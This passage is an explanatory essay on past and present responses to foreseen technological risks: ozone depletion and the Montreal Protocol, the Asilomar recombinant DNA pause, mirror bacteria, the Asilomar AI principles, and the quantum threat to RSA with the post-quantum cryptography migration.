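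On 23 June 1988, during a hot, dry summer in the United States, NASA climate scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99 percent sure the warming was not a natural fluctuation. AIP dates full public awareness of global warming to that summer, 21 years after Manabe and Wetherald's calculation and nine years after the Charney report.

Hansen's accompanying forecasts scored between 38 and 66 percent on the scale used for Exxon's, so most of the company's forecasts were more accurate than the ones that made the news. He predicted too much warming, partly because he assumed that methane and chlorofluorocarbons would build up faster than they did. Chlorofluorocarbons are greenhouse gases and also the main cause of ozone loss, and an international treaty was about to restrict them.

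### How spray cans could destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Most of it is in the stratosphere, the layer of air above about 10 to 15 kilometres, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were popular in spray cans and refrigerators because they don't burn, poison people or react with much else. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the CFCs eventually went:

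1. Chemists had found the two main CFCs throughout the lower air, in amounts that roughly matched everything factories had ever made. Nothing seemed to be removing them.
2. Molina and Rowland looked for ways in which the lower air might remove them and found none of importance. CFCs barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out, and the sunlight that reaches the lower air cannot break them up.
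3. The gases therefore drift upwards. At 20 to 40 kilometres, stronger ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine atoms. A CFC molecule would last between 40 and 150 years before this happened, so the amount in the air would rise to between 10 and 30 times the level of the early 1970s even if factories never increased their output.
4. A chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃). The resulting chlorine monoxide (ClO) then meets a loose oxygen atom (O) and gives up the one it took:

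   Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

   ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction cycle frees the chlorine again at the end, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. At 1972 production rates, CFCs would eventually release about 5 × 10⁷ chlorine atoms per second above each square centimetre of the Earth. Chemists believed that natural nitrogen oxides controlled the amount of ozone, and the natural supply of these was (2.5 to 15) × 10⁷ molecules per second over the same area. Chlorine monoxide also reacts with oxygen atoms six times as fast as the corresponding nitrogen oxide does.

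Industry would therefore be adding a chemical process comparable to the one that already limited the ozone layer. Molina and Rowland gave no percentage for the loss. They derived most of their argument from reaction rates measured in laboratories, but they knew only roughly how fast air mixes upwards. As with the warming of the oceans, the effect would come after a long delay, and the damage would continue for decades after people stopped using CFCs.

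Their calculation included only reactions between gases, and they acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how chlorine might react on the surface of particles in the stratosphere.

### Estimates that kept changing

In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that steady CFC production would eventually destroy about 7 percent of the world's ozone. It raised the figure to 16.5 percent in 1979, then cut it to between 5 and 9 percent in 1982 and to between 2 and 4 percent in 1984. Chemists' understanding of the basic cycle by which chlorine destroys ozone had not changed, but they kept remeasuring the speeds of other reactions that tie up chlorine or release it, and small corrections had large effects on the total.

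The United States acted on the early estimates before anyone had observed any loss of ozone. Many shoppers had already stopped buying CFC sprays when the government banned CFCs as propellants in nearly all spray cans in 1978. Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps, but the European Community, home to several large producers, agreed in 1980 only to cut its use of CFCs in sprays by 30 percent. The American ban did not cover refrigerators, foam or cleaning fluids, and as those uses grew, world production began to rise again in the 1980s.

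Chemical companies fought further rules. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they were dangerous. But in 1980 American producers and users formed a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. The Academy's estimates were falling, so they had some grounds for saying that further rules were not urgent.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than 30 percent since the 1970s. No model had predicted anything like it. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

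The explanation lay in reactions on particles, which Molina and Rowland had left out of their calculation. Winter winds around Antarctica trap air that gets cold enough to form clouds in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn harmless chlorine compounds into forms that sunlight breaks apart in spring, releasing a great deal of active chlorine at once. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb had also left out an important reaction, but Molina and Rowland had said in print that they did not know what particles would do.

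### The Montreal Protocol and the recovery

Governments had signed a general agreement to protect the ozone layer, the Vienna Convention, in March 1985, two months before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. On 16 September 1987 they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet established what caused the hole, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, maintained for that reason that the hole had played little part in the talks. It is hard to believe, though, that negotiators ignored something so prominent in the news.

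Halving the use of CFCs would only have slowed their build-up. Over the next few months, measurements from aircraft and a review of ozone records convinced most scientists that chlorine was causing the ozone loss. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. In 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. Every country has now joined the treaty.

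The ozone layer has begun to recover. Since about 2000, the level of ozone-destroying chemicals above Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way back to where it was before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 international assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next full report is due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

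The ozone hole in any single year provides little evidence about the trend. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The next year's hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, which NOAA (2026) attributed to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica. NASA's Paul Newman estimated that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine levels had been the same as in 2000.

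The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that factories still use some CFCs to make other chemicals, and that more of these gases are escaping than experts expected. *Repair delayed* (2026), in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, reports new research suggesting that such leaks, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to ten years.

Good evidence supports the ozone warning. In 2009 a group led by Newman simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3 percent a year. By 2065 that world had lost two-thirds of its ozone.

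### Why the responses differed

Climate negotiators tried to follow the ozone model. They signed a general convention in 1992 and then a treaty with binding limits, the Kyoto Protocol, in 1997. Its limits applied only to industrial countries, and the United States never ratified it. People have offered several reasons why this approach worked for ozone but not for carbon dioxide, and the details of the two cases help to test them.

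Substitutes for CFCs are the usual explanation for the different political results, but they explain only part of the difference. American companies could switch their spray cans to other gases or to simple pumps within a few years, whereas in 1988 the world got more than 80 percent of its energy from fossil fuels. European companies could have used the same pumps, yet their governments still resisted a ban. Good replacements for CFCs in refrigerators and electronics were not ready in 1987. DuPont had largely stopped looking for them around 1980 and said in 1986 that it could have some in about five years if regulation created a market. Substitutes made the treaty easier to accept, but the prospect of a treaty also led companies to develop them. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to reduce.

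Nearly all CFCs also came from a small number of chemical companies, so governments knew whom to regulate and could check whether production had stopped. A limit on carbon dioxide, by contrast, affects every power station and car. The CFC producers were well placed to organise against the rules and did so for about ten years, but having so few of them made a large difference once they changed their minds.

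Cost probably mattered more. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the two treaties in 2007 using estimates made at the time for the United States. The government had expected the Montreal Protocol to cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $3.5 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. For Kyoto, Sunstein cited a cost of $325 billion and benefits to Americans of only $12 billion. Those climate figures depend on how one values harm in the distant future and in other countries, which Nierenberg's committee and its critics had disagreed about. Still, the estimates help explain why the Reagan administration, which had welcomed Nierenberg's report, went on to support strict limits on CFCs. Cost alone can't explain the timing, though, because replacing spray cans was as cheap in Europe as in America.

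Visible harm is the weakest explanation for the different political results. The ozone hole was a demonstration event, and it probably helped governments tighten the treaty after 1987, but the American ban on sprays came seven years before anyone reported the hole. The heat of 1988 was a demonstration event of sorts for global warming, and it made the subject famous without leading to large cuts in emissions.

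Both industries organised against regulation, but in September 1986 the chemical companies' American lobby came out in favour of international limits. DuPont could expect to sell the replacements, and it preferred a treaty to an American law that would not bind its foreign competitors. Oil companies had no comparable substitute to sell. In the United States, corporations and conservatives spent heavily on spreading doubt about climate science, and AIP finds that American media did not clearly report until around 2005 that scientists had settled the matter. This opposition delayed action by years, but it can't be the whole explanation either, because worry about the climate grew stronger in most other countries than in the United States, and the world's emissions still kept rising.

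These causes overlap, and two cases are too few to measure how much each contributed. An industry with few producers and profitable replacements will have lower costs and less reason to continue its opposition, so three of the explanations may partly describe the same thing.

The quality of the early calculations does not explain the difference. By the time governments met in Montreal, the Academy's estimates of ozone loss had varied between 2 and 16.5 percent within eight years, and the latest was the lowest. The estimate of warming from carbon dioxide has been 3°C since 1979. Lead time does not explain the difference either. Governments agreed to binding international limits on CFCs 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper, but took 30 years after Manabe and Wetherald's to agree to much weaker binding limits on carbon dioxide.

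## Recombinant DNA: scientists who paused their own research

Molina and Rowland published their calculation about ozone in June 1974. A month later, eleven American biologists published a warning about their own research on recombinant DNA, but they had no calculation to support the warning. Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting pieces of DNA from different organisms and joining them. They can put it into a bacterium, which then copies the foreign genes every time it divides.

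The worry began with an experiment by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, who had joined DNA from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in mice, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. According to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*, he meant to copy the hybrid in *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says he did not plan to put it into bacteria. Either way, Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory feared that tumour genes would get into *E. coli* and endanger laboratory workers. Berg postponed the work because he could not be certain that his staff were safe. He also knew that many people now handling viruses were biochemists, who treated them as chemical reagents and were not used to microbiologists' precautions.

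In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others gave *E. coli* a gene for resistance to an antibiotic, and the gene worked. Biologists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the dangers, and the Academy asked Berg for help.

### The pause and the conference

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to the journal *Science*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked only for caution with other animal DNA. They admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine, they all observed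 the pause.

Time's *Doomsday* compared the letter to the physicists' attempt in 1939 to stop publishing their results. Unlike the physicists, who had kept experimenting, the biologists stopped the experiments and published freely, because they feared an accident and had no enemy in mind.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met for four days at Asilomar, a conference ground on the Californian coast, with a few lawyers and 16 journalists. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels:

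| Estimated risk | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards well understood and small | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations unlikely to make the organism more harmful | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates droplets |
| Moderate | A real chance of creating something that causes disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards, weakened bacteria |
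| High | Possible severe harm | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

They wanted scientists to keep postponing a few experiments, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous germs.

Calculating an experiment's risk would have required multiplying several quantities: how many bacteria escape, what fraction survive outside, how often they pass their new DNA to other organisms, and how often that DNA causes disease. The conference statement acknowledged that biologists knew little about how laboratory bacteria survive in nature, and nothing about whether bacteria carrying animal genes could infect animals. It called the first estimates of risk "intuitive". For example, it recommended moderate precautions for DNA from mammals and birds because such DNA seemed more likely than frog DNA to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. This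 was a reasonable expert judgement, but nobody could attach a probability to it. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter, but *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) recounts him heckling at Asilomar that they couldn't even measure the risks.

The participants' best idea was to reduce one of the unknowns by breeding bacteria that could hardly live outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, included this idea in its 1976 guidelines, which specified four grades of laboratory, P1 to P4, and three grades of bacterium, EK1 to EK3. On average, only one in 100 million EK2 bacteria should survive outside. A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so spilling one millilitre would leave about ten survivors, and spilling ten litres would leave about 100,000. This helps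 explain why the conference considered large-scale work riskier.

### Cambridge, Massachusetts

Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory was the first public test of the guidelines. On 23 June 1976, residents filled Cambridge city hall to question the scientists. In a recording in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room cannot follow their abbreviations.

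Two weeks later the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported, and it later extended the halt by three or four months. It also appointed a citizens' board, which recommended letting the work continue under the NIH guidelines with some additions. In February 1977 the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and unanimously adopted the board's recommendations. Even Vellucci voted for them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*. The new ordinance gave laboratory technicians seats on the committees that reviewed the research, which the NIH had not required.

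Cambridge Day (2026) calls this the first local law in the country on genetic experiments and says the debate led to the city's biotechnology boom. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted the companies anyway, but the law didn't keep them away.

### The missing measurements

Biologists soon began to work out the unknown quantities. In 1975 British bacteriologists reported that when volunteers swallowed K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, the bacteria disappeared from their guts within days. In June 1977 about 50 scientists, including specialists in infectious disease, met at Falmouth, Massachusetts. They concluded that adding foreign DNA could not make K-12 cause an epidemic, because the strain lacked several separate abilities that a germ needs to cause one.

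Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH tested Pollack's fear more directly. They used polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice and infects them at tiny doses. They put its DNA into *E. coli* in a maximum-containment laboratory, then fed the bacteria to mice or injected them. In results published in 1979, bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA infected none of the mice. Some hybrids with two copies joined end to end caused infection when injected, but much less readily than the virus itself. The route Pollack worried about was therefore possible in principle but very inefficient, at least for this virus.

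The NIH began relaxing its guidelines at the end of 1978. By the early 1980s it allowed most work with the E. coli strain K-12 under ordinary laboratory conditions. In 1982 the United States approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria. Congress never passed a law on the research.

### Three verdicts on Asilomar

At the fiftieth anniversary of the conference, the historian Luis Campos described three competing ways of remembering it (Clark, 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*). Some people see it as a model of responsible self-government, some as a needless disruption of science, and others as an elitist way of avoiding outside control.

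Admirers can point out that scientists respected the pause without any law requiring it, and that the NIH relaxed its rules as evidence came in. The National Library of Medicine adds that common rules helped the research move forward and calmed public fears. However, the lack of disasters is poor evidence that the rules worked if the hazard was small anyway. Restraint was also unusually easy, because only a handful of laboratories could do these experiments and most of the American ones relied on the NIH for money.

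In 1974 nobody knew whether engineered K-12 could cause an epidemic, and pausing two kinds of experiment for seven months was a small sacrifice for avoiding even an unlikely epidemic of cancer. The polyoma results suggest that the warning was a false alarm, which favours Watson's complaint that everyone should simply have got on with the work. But some of the evidence exists because the letter asked the NIH for a programme of experiments to evaluate the hazards. Keeping the strict rules after the Falmouth meeting is harder to defend, because they gave researchers years of extra work while the reasons for them were disappearing.

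Critics of self-government object to what the organisers left off the agenda. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), a campaign group opposed to genetic engineering, wrote that Asilomar dealt with "the means, not the ends". It excluded human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research. Cobb adds that scientists accepted rules partly because they feared the government would impose harsher ones. They did not discuss weapons because a treaty had supposedly dealt with them. Yet the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and members of the Soviet delegation were involved in it. A few weeks before the conference, Berg had been horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California were seeking a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had become public, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have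 looked like a way to get rich.

The defence of the narrow agenda is that it made agreement possible, and the 2025 anniversary meeting offers some support for that. About 300 people from six continents, including social scientists, artists and activists, met at Asilomar to discuss topics ranging from weapons to Indigenous knowledge. They produced 27 statements, called "entreaties", each of which needed support from only about 10 percent of participants. One bioengineer, Joff Silberg, called the meeting "the first leg of a relay race". Despite the wider agenda, participants said little about experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and Biosafety Now's *Spineless again* called two participants' remarks on the subject "way too weak". Civil society groups outside the meeting signed an open statement, published in GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), that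 scientists must not regulate themselves.

Cambridge is better evidence for the critics than the anniversary is. Its citizens' board had as narrow a task as the 1975 conference, but laypeople made the judgment. They accepted the scientists' main conclusion and added protections for technicians. Scientists who kept the decision to themselves because they feared an ignorant public were probably too pessimistic.

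### The warning about mirror bacteria

Biologists are now trying the same approach on an organism that does not exist. Many molecules in living things could come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but life uses only one form of each. Proteins are built from "left-handed" amino acids and DNA from "right-handed" units. The organism, called a mirror bacterium, would use the opposite forms of all these molecules. Chemists can already make some mirror proteins and stretches of mirror DNA, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

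In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror life themselves, urged that nobody should. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argued as follows:

1. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they would probably respond weakly to reversed ones.
2. The viruses that prey on bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many other predators might not be able to digest them.
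3. Some bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, and these are common enough in soil, water and animals' bodies.
4. A mirror bacterium might therefore spread through many ecosystems and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.

Each step is partly a judgement. The molecular biologist Andrew Ellington argued in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports simulations suggesting that few existing antibiotics would work on them. The evidence on immunity is less certain, partly because the sugars that help immune systems recognise invaders vary in handedness between species.

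Adamala and colleagues reject Asilomar's solution of weakening the organism, because they think that once a weakened mirror bacterium existed, removing its safeguards would be fairly simple. Scientists also could not repeat Rowe and Martin's method of making the feared organism and giving it to mice, because making a mirror bacterium is itself the danger. They can instead test its parts, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins. They can also use symmetry, since a mirror-image antibiotic should act on an ordinary bacterium exactly as the ordinary antibiotic would act on a mirror one.

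Two of the 38 scientists wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of nobody still trying to create mirror life. Nearly 100 people joined them in signing an appeal against it at the 2025 Asilomar meeting. Several American funders have refused to support such work, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, but Ireland found no binding one by February 2026. That month, WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) warned that catastrophic harm was plausible. In November, Glickstein and colleagues still estimated in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) that the technology was 10 to 30 years away.

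The scientists have given up little so far, because mirror bacteria have few foreseeable uses that chemists could not achieve in other ways. Scientists agree less about mirror ribosomes, the machinery that would assemble mirror proteins. These could make drugs easier to manufacture, but they would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. The influence of funders is also disputed. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that participants at a meeting in Geneva heard that governments had paid for the early research, while much of the support for the warnings came from philanthropies concerned with human extinction and the far future. This funding is a reason to check the argument, and the scientists who issued the warnings have asked others to do so.

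### The Asilomar AI principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, brought more than 100 AI researchers, executives and others to Asilomar. They adopted 23 principles, each with the support of at least 90 percent of the participants. Thousands of people later signed them, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. One principle called for efforts to reduce AI's risks "commensurate with their expected impact", which is close to the rule the biologists had adopted in 1975.

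The biologists had turned their rule into specific instructions. A researcher who wanted to copy frog DNA could look up which precautions to take, while experiments that copied the DNA of highly dangerous germs had to wait. The AI principles did not define levels of risk or postpone any experiments, and calls to slow AI development came later. The signatories also had no equivalent of the NIH, which could refuse to fund a laboratory that broke the rules.

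The AI researchers also faced much greater commercial pressure. In 1975 recombinant DNA had no practical applications, and the patent was still secret. By 2017 Google had already bought DeepMind for several hundred million dollars, and technology companies were competing for AI researchers. Cobb argues that the time to debate a technology is before large financial interests form around it, but the AI researchers met after those interests had formed.

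In 2023 Anthropic introduced "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The AI levels tie stricter safeguards to more dangerous abilities, as the 1975 statement did, but Anthropic decides which level each of its models needs.

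## Quantum computers and encryption: acting before the machine exists

A large enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects much of the internet. Unlike the biologists at Asilomar, cryptographers can calculate the danger they are worried about, and governments have set deadlines for replacing that encryption even though no one has built such a machine.

### What Shor proved

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret over a line that anyone can tap. A browser uses it to open a private connection to a bank. Digital signatures use similar mathematics to show that a software update comes from the company named on it.

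In RSA, one of the most widely used encryption systems, the owner of a key multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product, N. Anyone can encrypt a message with N, but decrypting it requires the two primes. In a 2,048-bit key, N has 617 digits, and nobody knows how to factor such a number on ordinary computers in a reasonable time.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a quantum computer could do it efficiently. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, illustrate the method with N = 77:

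1. Choose a number that shares no factor with 77, such as 18.
2. Work out the powers of 18, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. The remainders run 18, 16, 57 and so on, and first reach 1 at the 30th power. The period, r, is therefore 30.
3. Halve the period. The 15th power of 18 leaves a remainder of 43.
4. Look at the numbers on either side of 43. The largest factor that 42 shares with 77 is 7, and the largest that 44 shares with it is 11. These are the two primes.

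The method works because 18³⁰ − 1 is a multiple of 77 and also equals (18¹⁵ − 1)(18¹⁵ + 1), so each prime factor of 77 must divide one of those two brackets. Some starting numbers fail, such as 15, whose period is 5 and cannot be halved. But at least half of them succeed, so a few attempts are enough.

An ordinary computer can do all of this quickly except find the period. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, so it can compute the remainders for a vast range of powers in a single combined state. The quantum Fourier transform then makes most of the unhelpful outcomes cancel out, so a measurement will often reveal r.

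Longer RSA keys would give little protection. If the key were doubled from 2,048 to 4,096 bits, an attacker would need only about six times as many of the most resource-intensive operations and about twice as many error-corrected qubits, according to figures in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025).

Shor derived his result from the laws of quantum mechanics, and it holds for an ideal machine. Estimates of when someone will build a real one rest on extrapolation and judgement. RSA could also be broken without a quantum computer, since nobody has proved that ordinary computers cannot factor large numbers quickly. In September 2026 engineers using AI coding agents factored an 896-bit number on conventional hardware, which is a separate threat to old 1,024-bit keys.

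### How large the machine would have to be

Breaking a 2,048-bit key takes billions of operations without an error, but a quantum computer without error correction can run only thousands before one occurs. Engineers therefore plan to spread each "logical" qubit over many physical ones, so that the machine can detect and fix errors as it runs. This error correction would take up most of a code-breaking machine.

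Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that the job would take 20 million physical qubits. Six years later Gidney, who works at Google, cut the number to under a million, with a running time of less than a week. Both estimates assume a flat grid in which each qubit connects only to its neighbours and one operation in a thousand goes wrong. The 2025 total has three parts:

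| Part of the machine | Calculation | Physical qubits |
|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits in storage | 1,280 × 430 | 550,400 |
| Logical qubits in active use | 131 × 1,352 | 177,112 |
| Space for computing | 126 × 1,352 | 170,352 |
| Total | | 897,864 |

Gidney rounded this up to a million to leave some slack. The reduction came from better methods; the assumed hardware stayed the same. The 2019 design needed about 6,200 logical qubits. In 2024, three other researchers found a way to do the arithmetic approximately and in small pieces, which cut that to about 1,400. Gidney also stored idle qubits three times as densely as active ones.

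Gidney saw no way to cut the total by another factor of ten on the same physical assumptions. The lower estimates of 2026 rested on different assumptions. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) proposed breaking RSA-2048 with about 100,000 qubits. A Google paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), objected that this design would link each qubit to ten others, when nobody had yet demonstrated even the seven links of a rival design in superconducting hardware. The Pinnacle design would also take nearly a month to run. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) used single atoms as qubits.

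The lowest figure, 22,593 "cat qubits", came in October from Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work at Alice & Bob, a French company that builds them. Cat qubits naturally resist bit flips, one of the two main kinds of error, so they need less protection. The design assumes that a qubit suffers a bit flip only about once a century, far less often than anyone has measured. If bit flips came about once an hour, the design would need about 45,000 qubits.

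| Date | Estimate by | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours |
| May 2025 | Gidney | under 1 million | under a week |
| February 2026 | *The Pinnacle Architecture* | about 100,000 | nearly a month |
| October 2026 | Pappalardo and colleagues | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

The estimate has fallen almost 900-fold in seven years. Better methods account for a factor of about 20 under the same assumptions, and the remaining factor of about 40 depends on hardware that nobody has built.

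Existing machines are far smaller. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, has 105 qubits. Spreading a logical qubit over more of the chip's physical qubits reduced its error rate, as the theory predicts, but the best logical qubit still failed about once in 700 rounds of error correction. Gidney's design allows one failure in 10¹⁵. Pappalardo and colleagues, experts at a company that hopes to sell quantum computers, nevertheless expect attempts on RSA-2048 to become practical "in a few years".

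### Mosca's inequality

A spy can record encrypted messages today and keep them until a quantum computer can read them. Some secrets are therefore at risk long before the machine exists. The mathematician Michele Mosca turned this into a simple test, which he set out in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015). Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the encryption, and z the years until a code-breaking machine arrives. If

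x + y > z

then the owner of the data has started too late, because messages sent just before the replacement is finished will become readable while they still matter.

Suppose the machine is 15 years away and replacing encryption takes eight. A company that needs four years of secrecy has three years to spare, since 4 + 8 = 12. A foreign ministry that needs ten years of secrecy is already three years late. A hospital that must protect records for 25 years is 18 years late, and even replacing its encryption overnight would not protect records that somebody has already copied.

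The migration time y is long because encryption is built into so many products. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* contrasts broken cryptography with a software bug, which a company can patch once someone discovers it. A replacement for broken cryptography generally takes years to develop, and then every browser, bank card and server has to adopt it.

Signatures are less urgent than encryption. Someone who forges a signature in 2040 cannot go back and install a false software update in 2026, so for most signatures x is close to zero and organisations only need to finish replacing them before the machine arrives. This is a good reason to replace encryption first, as most organisations have done.

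Nobody knows z, but the inequality shows how early a machine would have to arrive for a given plan to fail. In June 2026 the American government gave its agencies until the end of 2030 to replace the encryption on their most important systems. A message sent under the old encryption at the end of 2030 that must stay secret for ten years is safe only if no adversary has a machine that can break it before the end of 2040.

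### Replacing the encryption

In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for methods that would resist attacks by both quantum and ordinary computers. It then ran a public competition in which anyone could attack the entries, and this exposed serious flaws. In 2022 two Belgian researchers broke SIKE, an entry that had survived several rounds, in about an hour on a single processor core.

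NIST published three standards for quantum-resistant cryptography in August 2024. The Quantum Journal describes ML-KEM as a method for agreeing on secret keys, ML-DSA as a method for signatures, and SLH-DSA as a backup for signatures. The first two rely on the difficulty of finding particular points in a lattice, a regular grid with hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA relies on different mathematics, in case someone solves the lattice problem.

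The new methods are about as fast as the old ones but bulkier. The smallest ML-DSA signature listed in slides by Regenscheid (2026), of NIST, is 2,420 bytes, while a comparable RSA signature is 384 bytes. The difference matters little on a laptop, but it could be a problem for satellite navigation signals or for cars that exchange short radio messages.

Governments then set deadlines. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), the order behind the 2030 date, gives agencies until the end of 2031 to move digital signatures to post-quantum methods and cites the risk that adversaries are collecting data to decrypt later. In October, NIST published its final plan, Moody, Perlner and colleagues' *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2026). It discourages use of the vulnerable methods after 2030 and forbids them under NIST standards after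 2035. The 2030 change applies to every key size, according to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026). Ivezic's *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones* (2026) counts such dates in 24 jurisdictions and reports that regulators keep setting earlier ones.

Some companies acted before regulators did. Cloudflare, which by its own account carries about a quarter of the internet, started work on the problem in 2017, as Caballar (2026) recounts in *Q-Day has already begun. Are you ready?*. It switched on the new encryption for all its customers' websites in 2022, two years before the standards were final. Cloudflare (2026) reported that by April 2026 the new encryption protected over 65 percent of the human traffic that reached it.

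That figure covers only the connection between a visitor and Cloudflare. Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* separately tracks how many of the websites' own servers are ready. Cloudflare also still had to replace its signatures. Even so, this is a large change in response to a threat that has not yet harmed anyone.

### The case for doubting the machine

Some scientists think a useful quantum computer will never exist. The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov has argued that engineers cannot control the enormous number of continuously varying quantities that describe even a thousand qubits. The mathematician Gil Kalai expects that noise will always be too high for error correction to work on a large scale. Sceptics can also point out that quantum computers have factored only tiny numbers so far.

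The factoring record is a poor guide, however, because the algorithm needs billions of correct operations and will keep failing until error correction works well, after which progress could look sudden. Willow's results also count against Kalai's view, though a single protected qubit is a long way from 1,400 working together. Pappalardo and colleagues propose an intermediate test, breaking an obsolete 512-bit system with about 6,700 cat qubits. This would be a useful demonstration event, but their full attack on RSA needs a machine only about 3.4 times as large, so the warning might be short.

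Those who want to replace the encryption now do not have to win this argument. Gidney does not expect a large enough machine by 2030, but supports the 2030 and 2035 dates because "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow."

Weighing the cost against the expected harm, as Rabi did with Fermi, supports the same conclusion. In 2024 the White House estimated that replacing the encryption on federal systems, excluding national security systems, would cost about $7.1 billion over ten years. If there is a 10 percent chance that a machine arrives in time to matter, the spending is worthwhile for any loss above $71 billion. Nobody can reliably estimate the cost of exposing a government's confidential records and letting attackers forge its signatures, but $71 billion is a reasonable guess. The sceptics may still be right that the warning is a false alarm.

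The precaution could fail if the new mathematics has a flaw. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an attack, found with unreleased Claude models, that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards (Otto, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, 2026). The attack requires a quantum computer, and Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) estimated that it would take longer than the life of the galaxy to run.

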